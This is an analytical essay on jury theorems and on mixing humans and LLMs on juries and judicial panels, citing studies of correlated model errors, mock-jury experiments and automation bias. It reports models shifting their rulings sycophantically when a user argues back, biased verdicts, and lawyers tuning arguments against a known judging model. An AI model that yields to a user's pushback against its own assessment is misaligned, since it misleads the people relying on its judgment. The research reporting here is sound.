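The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* sets out a common modern version of Condorcet's jury theorem, in which each member must be right more often than not both when the defendant is guilty and when the defendant is innocent. A program that always votes to convict fails this test, even if its average score is high because most defendants are guilty. Condorcet also assumed that members are equally accurate. If two people who are each right 55% of the time join a machine that is right 80% of the time, and the majority decides, accuracy falls from the machine's 80% to about 70%.

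Members who never speak to each other may still not vote independently, because they see the same evidence. A witness who lies convincingly can mislead all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more realistic theorem that allows for such cases. Under this theorem, larger groups still do better, but their accuracy levels off at roughly the share of cases in which the evidence points towards the truth. A machine that reads only the transcript might not be swayed by a lying witness's charm, but the false testimony could still mislead it.

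Contact between members can create further dependence. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites an analysis of 58 cases from a randomized trial in which an LLM and a clinician each listed possible diagnoses. The LLM's list included every diagnosis on the clinician's list in 48% of cases when the LLM answered second, and in 3% when it answered first.

Jurors may not vote sincerely even when they all want the right verdict. Suppose a juror on a panel of nine believes the defendant is guilty. Her vote matters only if the other eight split four to four, which would mean that four competent colleagues think the defendant is innocent. That gives her a reason to doubt her own impression, and perhaps to vote against it. Her reasoning assumes that the others are voting sincerely, so it fails if everyone follows it. A machine normally votes on the case alone, unless someone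 has instructed it to consider the other votes.

### Two humans and one machine

Now let two humans be right with probability $p$ and a machine with probability $a$, all independently. The machine's vote counts only when the humans disagree, so the panel's accuracy is

$$p^2 + 2p(1-p)a.$$

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) derive the same formula in *The hybrid confirmation tree* for a procedure that consults the second human only if the first human and the machine disagree. In their six datasets, this procedure did better than a vote among three humans, but the machine alone did better than both.

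The formula shows how this can happen. For humans who are right 70% of the time, it gives:

| Machine's accuracy | Accuracy of the three-member majority | More accurate choice |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78.4% | Majority |
| 80% | 82.6% | Majority |
| 84.5% | 84.5% | No difference |
| 90% | 86.8% | Machine alone |

A machine at 90% makes the panel far better than three humans would be, so there is augmentation. There is no synergy, because the two humans overrule the machine when it is right more often than they rescue it when it is wrong. To find the point at which the panel and the machine are equally accurate, set the formula equal to $a$ and solve:

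$$a = \frac{p^2}{p^2 + (1-p)^2}.$$

With $p = 0.7$, this is about 84.5%. With humans who are right 90% of the time, it is 98.8%, so a panel of experts can still improve on a machine that is considerably more accurate than any of them.

The same threshold appears if one asks how much each vote should weigh. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, showed that a member who is right with probability $p$ should have a weight proportional to

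$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A panel can combine votes from unequal members using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. If the two verdicts start out equally likely, a vote from someone who is right 70% of the time makes the odds 7 to 3 in favor of that member's verdict. Further independent votes multiply the odds. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each vote adds the logarithm of its odds to its side's total, and the panel picks the side with the larger total. This is the most accurate rule if errors are independent, each member is equally reliable on both kinds of case, and the two kinds of mistake are equally bad.

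A human at 70% gets a weight of 0.85 and a machine at 80% gets 1.39. Two humans who agree have a combined weight of 1.69 and outvote the machine, so weighting gives the same result as a simple majority. A machine at 90% has a weight of 2.20, which is more than both humans together, so the best rule is to follow the machine every time. The machine's weight overtakes theirs at the 84.5% break-even point. On a panel of two humans and one machine, weighting can only produce a simple majority or leave every decision to the machine.

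A third human changes this. Three humans at 70% have a combined weight of 2.54, enough to overrule a 90% machine if they are unanimous. The panel is then right if the machine is right and at least one human agrees with it, or if the machine is wrong and all three humans are right:

$$0.9 \times (1 - 0.3^3) + 0.1 \times 0.7^3 \approx 0.91.$$

That beats the machine by one percentage point but takes three people's time. It also requires the panel to know how accurate its members are, which a criminal court can rarely establish.

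### When machines repeat each other's mistakes

Suppose a panel has two humans who are each right 70% of the time and three machines that are each right 80% of the time. If all five make mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90.8% of the time. If the three machines are copies of one model and always give the same answer, they form a majority by themselves, so the panel is right 80% of the time and the humans' votes never change the result.

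Different models fall somewhere between these extremes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that shows what the error correlation $\rho$ does to a pair. If the members are wrong at rates $e_1$ and $e_2$, the chance that both are wrong is

$$e_1e_2 + \rho\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}.$$

Two machines that are each wrong in 20% of cases are both wrong in 4% of cases if their errors are independent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.39, both are wrong in about 10% of cases.

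The figure of 0.39 comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, who tested nine LLMs from seven developers as voting members of an all-machine panel. They decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli marked them against the majority answer of 100 people. To express the overlap in their errors, Kohli used a formula from survey research for the number of independent votes that would carry the same information:

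$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\rho},$$

where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\rho$ is their average correlation. For the nine models this is 2.18. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise it above about 2.6.

The panel of nine models was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member on 71.8%. A panel of independent judges with the same individual accuracies would have been right on about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Unanimity was therefore weak evidence, since the models were wrong 9% of the time when all nine agreed. Giving better judges more weight hardly helped, even when Kohli used the correct answers to set the weights. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

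Suppose that the three machines in the five-seat example act as copies of one another in 39% of cases and independently in the rest, which gives each pair a correlation of 0.39. The panel's accuracy is then about 86.6%. A panel of four independent humans and one machine would reach 86.3%, so replacing two of those humans with machines that are ten points more accurate gains almost nothing. In practice, the mostly human panel would do somewhat worse than 86.3%, since people share mistakes too.

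Kohli's models are now old, but newer ones are not necessarily more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so models may become less independent as they improve.

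Buying models from several developers may do little to reduce the mistakes they share. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models with a method that reads a model's judgment of a claim from its internal activity instead of its written answer. Pairing models from different families cut the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with a second version of the method. That share depended more on how often each model was wrong than on who had made the models.

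Even adding a different type of software to a panel may not reduce shared mistakes much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared how LLMs and "decision models", another kind of automated judge, mark work against set criteria. The LLMs repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Some of this overlap may come from the answer key, because the study, like Kohli's, counts disagreement with human raters as a mistake. If the raters followed an unwritten convention, the machines would all miss it and appear to make the same mistake.

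Correlations between pairs of members also don't determine how often the whole panel is wrong at once. If three members are each wrong half the time, with no correlation between any two of them, all three could be wrong together in a quarter of cases, an eighth or none. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, therefore measured how often every model in a group fails on the same question. In such cases no vote can reach the right answer, however the panel weights its members, because nobody has proposed it.

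Chen tested 67 models available in June 2026. All of them failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, about two and a half times the rate expected from their pairwise correlations. A faulty answer key or marking program would produce the same pattern, so the true rate of shared failure could be lower. On the tasks Chen studied, combining models rarely beat using the best one alone.

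Courts could find some shared errors without knowing the correct answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about opposite claims in separate questions, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error, whichever claim is true. The check misses models that are consistently wrong, so two machines that both reject a true alibi and accept its opposite would pass.

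### Do people and machines make the same mistakes?

A machine that errs on different cases from the people on a panel can help them even if it is no more accurate than they are. There are reasons to expect the errors of doctors and LLMs to differ. Amoei and colleagues point out that doctors make mistakes when they are tired or have recently seen a similar patient, while an LLM's answer may change when the same facts are reordered. But LLMs learn from text that people wrote, so they may pick up the habits of thought that mislead doctors.

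Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, compared physicians with five LLMs on 2,133 written medical cases. When an LLM left the correct diagnosis off its list of five, a physician named it in 30% to 38% of those cases, depending on the model. A physician and an LLM also gave the same wrong diagnosis less often than two LLMs did. The researchers combined the separate answers afterwards, weighting them by past accuracy, so the LLMs were voting members and no physician saw their answers. Mixed groups did better than physicians or LLMs alone, and adding one of the better LLMs to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician.

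This result may not carry over fully to a trial. There are tens of thousands of possible diagnoses, so people who are wrong tend to give different answers, while those who are right give the same one. A jury chooses only between guilty and not guilty, so any two members who are wrong must agree.

Evidence from simpler choices is mixed. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* compares the judgments of an AI system and a majority of experts on 89 research pitches in management. The system was wrong on 37% and the expert majority on 58%, so if their errors were independent, both would have been wrong on about 22%. The actual overlap was also 22%, which corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.03 between their errors.

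Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, found that human and machine errors overlapped in ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. They looked at cases where one person and a machine disagreed, and checked the answer of a second person who had seen neither opinion. If people's errors were unrelated to the machine's, the second person should have done about equally well whether the machine or the first person was right. Instead, the second person was right 71% of the time when the machine was right and 47% when the machine was wrong, so the cases the machine got wrong were evidently harder for people too.

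How often people and machines make the same mistakes probably depends on what makes a case hard. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), people did worst on mathematics and reasoning and best on questions about images, while 18 AI models showed the opposite order. So human members might help a panel more when it has to interpret security footage than when it has to follow a chain of payments. But Amoei and colleagues cite evidence that in breast screening, tumours that are difficult for radiologists are also difficult for software.

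People are not independent of each other either. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), researchers combined separate human judgments from a cancer diagnosis task into committees. Individuals were right 67.8% of the time and committees 70.5%, but the committees would have reached 75.6% if their members' errors had been independent. In five of the six datasets in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, people's decisions resembled other people's more than they resembled the machine's. Kohli estimates that simulated panels of ten people were worth four to six independent votes, about twice as many as the nine LLMs.

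The gap between LLMs and humans in error correlation looks larger in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three LLMs on 568 questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The human figures come from earlier research, so the comparison is rough.

A hospital can measure how often its clinicians and its software make the same mistakes. Amoei and colleagues propose having the two judge the same cases separately, then counting how often both are right, only one is right, or both are wrong. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, the clinicians are wrong in 9.5% and the software in 7.5%. Independent errors would coincide in about 0.7% of cases. If both are wrong in 1.5%, the second reader gives the hospital less protection than it would if the errors were independent.

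When members make different mistakes, weighting their votes can improve the group's answer. In *Wisdom from Diversity* (2025), plain averages of human and LLM answers generally fell between the human-only and LLM-only results. Mixed groups did best when a program learned how much weight to give each member. It gave the most weight to strong performers, usually LLMs, and to groups of humans who made up for the LLMs' weaknesses.

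### Why unanimity behaves differently

Suppose the panel of two humans at 70% and a machine at 80% must be unanimous, and everyone votes once without discussion. All three are right in 39.2% of cases and all three are wrong in 1.8%. The panel therefore reaches a verdict in only 41% of cases, and 95.6% of those verdicts are right. The value of requiring unanimity depends heavily on what happens in the other 59%.

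In *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer studied a rule under which a single vote to acquit leads to an acquittal. They showed that this rule protects the innocent less well if jurors think about when their votes matter, even though it seems to offer the strongest protection a voting rule can.

Take twelve jurors whose private impressions are each right 70% of the time, with guilt and innocence equally likely at the start. If all twelve vote sincerely, they convict an innocent person about once in two million trials, but convict only 1.4% of the guilty. Now consider a juror who privately leans towards innocence. Her vote changes the outcome only if the other eleven have all voted guilty. If they are sincere, eleven impressions of guilt stand against her one of innocence, and the odds of guilt are

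$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{10} \approx 4{,}800 \text{ to } 1.$$

She should vote guilty. But if every juror did so regardless of the evidence, she could learn nothing from the other votes and should go back to trusting her own impression. If jurors want to convict only when they are at least 90% sure, the stable outcome is for those who lean towards innocence to vote guilty about half the time. The jury then convicts about 13.5% of the guilty and 0.5% of the innocent. Adding jurors leaves the rate of wrongful convictions near 0.5% under unanimity, but lowers it towards zero under majority rule.

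Real jurors may not reason like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people may be unable or unwilling to do so, and that many care about voting honestly for its own sake. Discussion also weakens the effect, because a juror who has heard the others' opinions does not have to infer them from an imagined vote. In practice, a deadlocked jury often leads to a retrial rather than an acquittal, so a lone dissenter has less power than in the model.

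A machine could strengthen the incentive for human jurors to vote against their own impressions. Suppose jurors know the machine is right 90% of the time and votes on the evidence alone. A human's vote can matter only if the machine has voted guilty, which favours guilt by 9 to 1. If a juror's private impression favours innocence by 7 to 3, the two together still favour guilt by almost 4 to 1, before counting anyone else's vote. The juror therefore has a reason to defer to the machine without having seen its vote.

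Discussion creates another problem if one member never yields. A program that issues a score and takes no part in the discussion is such a member. If the verdict must be unanimous, the others can only agree with the unyielding member or leave the jury deadlocked. If they always give in to a machine that is right 80% of the time, the panel is also right 80% of the time, less than the 82.6% it would reach by majority vote. If they hold out whenever they disagree, the panel reaches a verdict only in the 41% of cases where all three agreed from the start.

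### Does diversity beat ability?

Lu Hong and Scott Page (2004) made a stronger claim for mixed groups in *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers*. In their computer simulation, agents searched a large circle of numbers for the highest value. Each agent had a short list of step lengths. It checked the number each step ahead would reach, moved if that number was higher, and stopped when no step led to an improvement. In a group, the next agent continued from where the last one stopped. Groups of the best individual searchers did worse on average than groups picked at random, because the best searchers had similar lists and stopped in the same places.

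Hong and Page also proved that a group drawn at random from a large enough pool of candidates will outperform an equally large group of the best individuals. The theorem assumes that no agent always finds the best answer alone, and that for any answer short of the best, some agent can improve on it.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized both the theorem and the simulation. Thompson argued that the theorem is trivial because its assumptions guarantee that a sufficiently varied group never gets stuck, while the "best" group from a large enough pool consists of copies of a single agent, which together can do no more than one. Thompson also argued that the simulation showed the well-known usefulness of randomness in searching and had nothing to do with diversity among people.

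Daniel Singer (2019) replied to the second point in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, finding that groups chosen for their different search rules did better than groups chosen at random. This suggests that the differences themselves helped. Patrick Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) limited the claim in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*. Hong and Page had scattered the numbers at random, so a rule that worked well on one problem had little advantage on the next. On smoother problems, where skill carries over, groups of the best performers could win.

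Thompson's objection to the theorem is mathematically sound, but a panel of machines could realistically consist of near-copies. When Kohli kept only the best model from each of the seven developers, the panel's value fell to 1.93 independent votes, a slightly larger drop than the loss of two judges would explain. The best models made their mistakes on the same difficult items.

Diversity can do less for a jury than for the agents in Hong and Page's search simulation. Those agents can all see which number is higher, so the group needs only one of them to find a better answer. A jury has no such score, and a lone member who is right loses the vote unless the others can be persuaded. A court that wanted three machine members would have to test the candidates on the same cases and compare their mistakes as well as their scores, because the three most accurate programs might make the same mistakes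 and decide little better together than one would alone.

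## How machine jurors and judges decide compared with people

Before adding a machine to a panel, a court would need to know how it votes on its own. Researchers usually study this by giving LLMs a case that people have already judged. In these experiments, the LLMs decided alone or with other machines, never on a panel with humans. The results therefore show how a machine would initially vote on a hybrid panel, but not how the human members would respond to it.

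### The threshold for guilt

*LLMs as Jurors* (Sun, Zappalà and colleagues, 2025) repeated a mock-jury experiment on sexual assault that Fraser and colleagues had run with people in 2023. The LLMs read an eight-page trial transcript, estimated the probability of guilt from 0 to 100 and gave a verdict. The researchers varied the defendant's race (Black or white), the defendant's job (landscaper or dentist), the number of accusers (one or five) and the time between the alleged assault and the report (5, 20 or 35 years). Three models (GPT-4o, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) judged each of the 24 resulting versions 32 times.

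The LLMs gave higher probabilities of guilt than people did, averaging about 64 against 59. But they convicted in only 21% of their judgments, compared with 49% for people, so they seem to have required more certainty. If the probability estimates followed a bell curve, the cut-off for a guilty verdict was about 74 for the LLMs and about 60 for people. With the human cut-off, the LLMs would have convicted about 63% of the time. The cut-offs and the 63% figure are rough, partly because they treat three different models as one group.

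A cut-off of 74 is arguably closer than one of 60 to the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt. It would still move a mixed panel towards acquittal, most of all on a jury that must be unanimous.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's estimates stayed close to 62 in every version of the case, and its odds of convicting were less than 3% of o1-preview's. On this case, the model behaved almost like a juror who had decided to acquit before the trial, though a court could easily mistake its consistency for careful judgment.

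The LLMs also answered nine questions before giving a verdict, such as how credible the accuser was. These questions probably do not explain the low conviction rate, because GPT-4o and Claude convicted only 26% of the time in a pilot study without them.

### Shared biases and new ones

Some of the LLMs' biases matched those of the human jurors. Both groups were harsher on white defendants, whose odds of conviction by an LLM were 1.6 times those of Black defendants. Both were also harsher when more people made allegations, and the odds of conviction by an LLM were 18 times as high with five accusers as with one. Many legal systems restrict evidence of other alleged offences because it can prejudice a jury, and these results suggest that machine jurors would need the same restrictions.

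Other biases were clearer in the LLMs than in people. The LLMs convicted more often when the accuser had reported after 5 years rather than 35, and slightly more often when the defendant was a dentist. Neither detail had a robust effect on the human jurors.

In a second test, Sun and colleagues gave the models both versions of the trial together and asked which defendant was more likely to be guilty. o1-preview always chose the landscaper over the dentist, although the models had been harsher on dentists when they judged each case separately. This makes it hard to check a machine for bias, because an auditor who used only one of these methods could conclude that it favoured the rich or the poor, depending on which one they chose.

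A machine that is lenient towards a defendant whom the transcript labels as Black may still be biased against defendants who speak African American English. Sun and colleagues cite Hofmann and colleagues (2024), who found that LLMs were more likely to convict speakers of this dialect even when the text did not mention race. A trial transcript contains the defendant's own words, so removing the race label would not remove signs of dialect.

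### What consistency means for a machine

The LLMs' estimates varied much less than people's, with standard deviations of 2.7 to 11.8 points, compared with 22 to 32 in the human experiment. The comparison is imperfect because the human figures describe disagreement among many people, while each LLM figure describes one model answering repeatedly. Some of the LLMs' consistency also comes from the researchers' choice of temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are.

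Commercial products can be much less consistent. Schweitzer and Salerno (2025) compared AI-generated mock jurors on two cases and found that the mock jurors' predictions differed from human decisions, from one another and from their own earlier answers. Holland & Hart, an American law firm, quotes this finding on a blog that recommends human jury consultants instead.

### Precedent against sympathy

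Judges are supposed to ignore some things that sway jurors. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) tested whether an LLM ignores them by repeating an experiment that Spamann and Klöhn had run with 31 American federal judges and later with 91 law students. Participants decided an appeal by a military leader convicted of aiding war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. The legal question was whether a conviction required that his help be specifically directed at the crimes.

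In Spamann and Klöhn's experiment, participants read an earlier ruling that supported either upholding or reversing the conviction. They also read about either a remorseful defendant who had worked for reconciliation after the war, or one who showed no remorse and ridiculed the court. The experiment treated the defendant's character as legally irrelevant, although Posner and Saran concede that a judge might take remorse as a clue to the defendant's original intent.

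When the defendant was sympathetic and the precedent went against him, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 of its attempts. About 91% of the students upheld it, but only about 40% of the judges did. Across all versions, GPT-4o responded to the precedent and showed no significant response to sympathy. The judges showed no significant response to the precedent, but they were about 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the conviction of the unsympathetic defendant, yet none of them mentioned sympathy in their written reasons.

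The 31 judges were split across four versions, with only about eight per version, so the exact percentages are unreliable. The judges also had limited time, and three of them gave reasons that supported the opposite of their decision, which GPT-4o never did.

Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. They told it that sympathy influences real judges and that it should take sympathy into account. It mentioned the defendant's good works but dismissed them. When they asked it to follow legal realism, which accepts that policy and morality influence judges, it still upheld every conviction and gave policy reasons for the rule it was already applying.

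They also repeated the experiment on newer models, including GPT-4.1, Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 3 Pro, though not GPT-5.2, OpenAI's latest model at the time. In 12 of 14 repeats, the model's decisions were closer to the students' than to the judges'. But a model could be closer to the students and still resemble neither group, as Gemini 3 Pro did. Its rates of upholding the conviction differed from the students' by an average of 33 percentage points, more than the 21 points that separated GPT-4o from the judges.

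Llama 4 Scout and, at one setting, GPT-4.1 did favour the sympathetic defendant. Posner and Saran suggest that newer models noticed the subtle cues because they could read every document in full, while GPT-4o had read summaries of the longest ones. This explanation is doubtful because the cues appeared only in the agreed facts and the lawyers' briefs, which GPT-4o had received in full.

### Two readings of formalism

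Legal scholars call it formalism when a judge decides by legal rules alone. The case for formalism is simple here, since a defendant's charm should not determine whether he is found guilty. Posner and Saran also discuss a study of bail in New York, where the law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would not appear in court. A program that predicted this risk could have cut jailing by about 42% without increasing crime. The judges did worse partly because they also considered factors the law excluded, such as the seriousness of the charge.

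The case against formalism is that no legislature can foresee every situation. Judges sometimes depart from a rule to avoid a cruel or absurd result, and this may help maintain public trust in the courts. Posner and Saran lean towards this view. They argue that if GPT-4o were a better judge than the professionals, law students would be too, which few people believe.

That argument proves less than they claim. Students could be better than judges at ignoring an irrelevant fact and still be worse at most of a judge's work. The experiment tested one appeal, with no witnesses to assess and no trial to run. It gives a reason to want a machine's vote on a narrow legal question, but little evidence about whether the machine should decide whole cases.

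LLMs may be formalistic because of how they are trained. Judges publish legal reasons for their decisions even when something else influenced them, as the judges in this experiment did. A model trained on published opinions learns how judges justify decisions, which may differ from how they reach them.

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, studied the conflict between legal rules and fair results in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with lay people and legal professionals, including judges. People balanced the rule against the fairness of the result. The LLMs largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded legal rules when told to do justice.

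Instructions can change how formalist these models are. Whoever writes a machine judge's instructions can decide in advance how it will resolve the conflict between law and justice in every case, while a human judge given the same instructions still weighs the two.

Precedent had little effect on the LLMs in Katz and Zamir's experiments but a strong effect on GPT-4o in the war crimes appeal. At least some of these tests used the same model, so the type of case or the wording of the instructions probably matters.

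### Three chatbots acquit

The three AI jurors in the University of North Carolina's mock robbery trial were ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. According to UNC School of Law, law students gave live testimony and arguments, which software converted to text for the three systems. ChatGPT at first leaned towards conviction because the victim had identified the defendant immediately and consistently. Claude argued that standing nearby did not prove a shared intention to rob, and Grok was undecided. After several rounds of discussion, all three voted to acquit.

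This was a demonstration of one case, and no human jury watched the same performance for comparison. The judge who convicted the real defendant had heard different witnesses. The acquittal fits the high threshold for guilt that Sun and colleagues found, but a second run might have ended differently. The law school's account does not list which versions of the three systems took part.

The panel that discussed the trial afterwards raised two problems that a larger experiment could investigate. Matthew Kotzen, a philosopher, noticed that the systems called themselves undecided while giving confidence scores of around 0.55. If those scores were probabilities of guilt, the systems should have voted not guilty, because 55% is far from proof beyond reasonable doubt. Eisha Jain, a law professor, objected that the systems argued like lawyers, whereas human jurors draw on their own experience, such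 as remembering how they made decisions at fifteen. She also doubted that a machine would consider acquitting someone on the grounds that the case should never have come to a criminal court, as human juries sometimes do.

### Machine jurors who hardly move

ChatGPT's change of mind may be unusual. *12 Angry AI Agents* (Ersoz, 2026) recreated the jury from the 1957 film *12 Angry Men*, in which one juror gradually persuades the other eleven to acquit. Twelve copies of one model, each playing a character from the film, debated the evidence and voted every twelve turns. The program declared a hung jury if no vote changed in three consecutive rounds.

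Seventeen of 18 runs ended without a verdict. GPT-4o's jurors changed their votes about once per run, even when Ersoz told them to keep an open mind. The same instruction raised the average for Llama 4 Scout's jurors from two changes to six. Llama's jurors reached the only verdict, an acquittal, in a version that did not assign them their first votes.

Ersoz attributes GPT-4o's rigidity to heavier training on human feedback. Comparing two models cannot establish this, since they also differ in size, design and training data. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4o played its scripted roles well. The scripts gave each juror a set of prejudices and arguments and, in two-thirds of the runs, a first vote. A model that plays a stubborn bigot convincingly will not change its vote, so its rigidity here is weak evidence of how it would behave without an assigned role.

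Newer models also often keep to a first verdict. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) tested 20 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on JuryBench, a new collection of 500 invented and deliberately controversial criminal cases. Each model played twelve jurors with different backgrounds and politics, who voted separately without deliberating. They judged the cases with and without a statement in which the defendant pleaded for sympathy, explained the act or expressed remorse.

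The statement left the verdict unchanged in 68% to 86% of comparisons, depending on the model. It made verdicts harsher on average for 15 of the 20 models. Claude Opus 4.6 became more lenient in 8% of comparisons and harsher in 14%, while GPT-5.5 moved in each direction in about 9%. In their written reasons, some simulated jurors took regret as an admission of guilt or pointed to inconsistencies in the defendant's account, which may explain why a plea can backfire. Some of the changes may also be due to chance, because a model can answer the same question differently on a second attempt.

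The simulated jurors' assigned backgrounds mattered more than the emotional force of the statement. They were generally more lenient towards defendants whose background suited their politics, and conservative jurors were harsher than liberal ones. Wu notes that research on human juries has found similar patterns. A model that has learned what people say about conservatives and liberals could produce the same patterns by imitating stereotypes, so a court that gave its machine juror a personality would probably also give it that personality's supposed prejudices.

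### Machine judges whom a good advocate can move

Other results from 2026 seem to contradict the view that machine judges are rigid. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested 20 machine judges on 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The human judges had disagreed in every case, so good lawyers could reasonably support either side. Four LLMs wrote arguments for both parties. Each machine judge then read the facts and one argument for each side, written by different LLMs.

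Each advocate argued for either party at random. If the quality of the arguments made no difference, any two advocates should therefore win equally often. Suttle and Lillis measured how far a judge departs from this as

$$p_2 = \frac{|m_1 - m_2|}{2n},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two advocates' wins in $n$ cases against each other. A score of 0 means that the choice of advocate made no difference, and 0.5 means that one advocate always won. Adding 0.5 to the score gives the better advocate's win rate.

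All 20 judges favoured some advocates over others. The strongest advocate beat the weakest in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the judge. Suttle and Lillis also checked how often a judge changed its ruling when they swapped the order of the two arguments, and how often it abandoned its first ruling after reading an argument for the other side only. Four of the judges show how different the patterns can be:

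| Machine judge | Strongest advocate's win rate against the weakest | Changed ruling when arguments swapped order | Changed ruling after a one-sided argument | Changed ruling when the same argument came as a reply to its own ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 (chat) | 90% | 16% | 76% | 59% |
| GPT-5-nano (minimal reasoning) | 63% | 58% | 82% | 77% |

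The other columns show that GPT-5-nano was the least reliable judge, although its low persuadability score in the first column makes it look the most independent. It accepted most one-sided arguments, and when it compared two, their order often decided the result. Its persuadability score was low because it could not tell a strong argument from a weak one. A court that tested only whether good advocates won too often could choose this model by mistake.

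Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely changed its ruling when it read the opposing argument in a fresh conversation. It changed its ruling five times as often when the conversation included its first ruling and a user replied with the argument. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, which training for helpfulness can produce. This would matter on a hybrid panel, where human members might argue with the machine after it has voted.

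Courts hear both sides in order to learn from them, so it is not necessarily a fault for a judge to be persuaded. The machine judges responded a little to legal substance. In all eight comparisons, an advocate that had been given a summary of the arguments from the real case beat a copy of itself that had not, though usually by a small margin. But the judges also seemed to respond to features that human experts did not value. They consistently found GPT-4o the weakest advocate, while neither of the two law graduates who compared the arguments ranked it last. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs, so their judgments are an uncertain standard.

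### How both results can hold

Models changed their decisions at similar rates in a study that stresses their rigidity and one that stresses their persuadability. In Wu's JuryBench, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 changed their verdicts in about 17% to 18% of comparisons after a defendant's statement. In Suttle and Lillis's study, GPT-5.1 changed its ruling about as often after a one-sided legal argument. Wu emphasises the large majority of verdicts that stayed the same, whereas Suttle and Lillis look for cases that a better advocate could win. The comparison is rough because the cases differed and Wu counted changes in either direction.

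The kind of persuasion also matters. A defendant's plea adds emotion and a self-interested account without changing the evidence, while a legal argument gives the judge a legally recognised reason to choose one side when the law could support either. A formalist machine should respond more to the legal argument, so an LLM that ignores a defendant's remorse may still rule for the party with the better lawyer.

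Instructions also affect the result. The jurors in Ersoz's simulation had to stay in character as people from a film, while Suttle and Lillis told their judges to decide as a court would. The North Carolina jurors had no film roles, and they reached agreement.

Suttle and Lillis did not give human judges the same pairs of arguments, so their results cannot show that machines are easier to persuade than people. A lawyer with access to the model that will judge a case could try hundreds of versions of an argument on it before the trial and use the one that won most often, which isn't possible with a human judge. Wu reports that some lawyers have started to test their cases on simulated juries. If many courts used the same model, an argument that worked in one court might work in all of them.

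## When people defer to a machine's advice

A machine that only gives advice can change a decision only if someone follows the advice. In nearly all experiments on whether people do, a machine advises one person, who decides alone.

Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, who studied airline pilots, gave automation bias its standard definition in 1998. It consists of errors people make when they use a machine's signals as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", or a shortcut that saves them from checking. People make omission errors when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, and commission errors when they follow a machine's wrong recommendation.

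Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, point out that following a machine's wrong advice counts as automation bias only if the person could have found evidence against it. In an earlier experiment by Mosier's group, pilots in a simulated engine fire used an automated checklist with an instruction to shut down the engine that was not burning. Three-quarters did so, although the cockpit instruments contradicted the checklist. Only a quarter of pilots with a traditional checklist made the same mistake. A pilot who had no working instruments, or no time to read them, would not have shown automation bias by following the automated checklist.

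Jovchevski and colleagues call the bias toward a machine's advice weak when a pilot follows the advice without looking at the instruments, and strong when the pilot sees that the instruments contradict the advice but follows it anyway. Telling people to check can help only with the weak form.

Automation bias is easy to confuse with complacency, which means paying too little attention to a machine or its task, whether or not anything goes wrong. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) quotes an email from Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, who tested the company's Autopilot in 2016 and missed his motorway exits because he was busy with calls and messages. This was complacency, because he had stopped watching the road but had not accepted a wrong answer over evidence he could have checked.

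Relying on a better judge is not a bias. A person who always follows a more accurate machine will sometimes make a mistake because of its advice, but will make fewer mistakes overall than they would alone.

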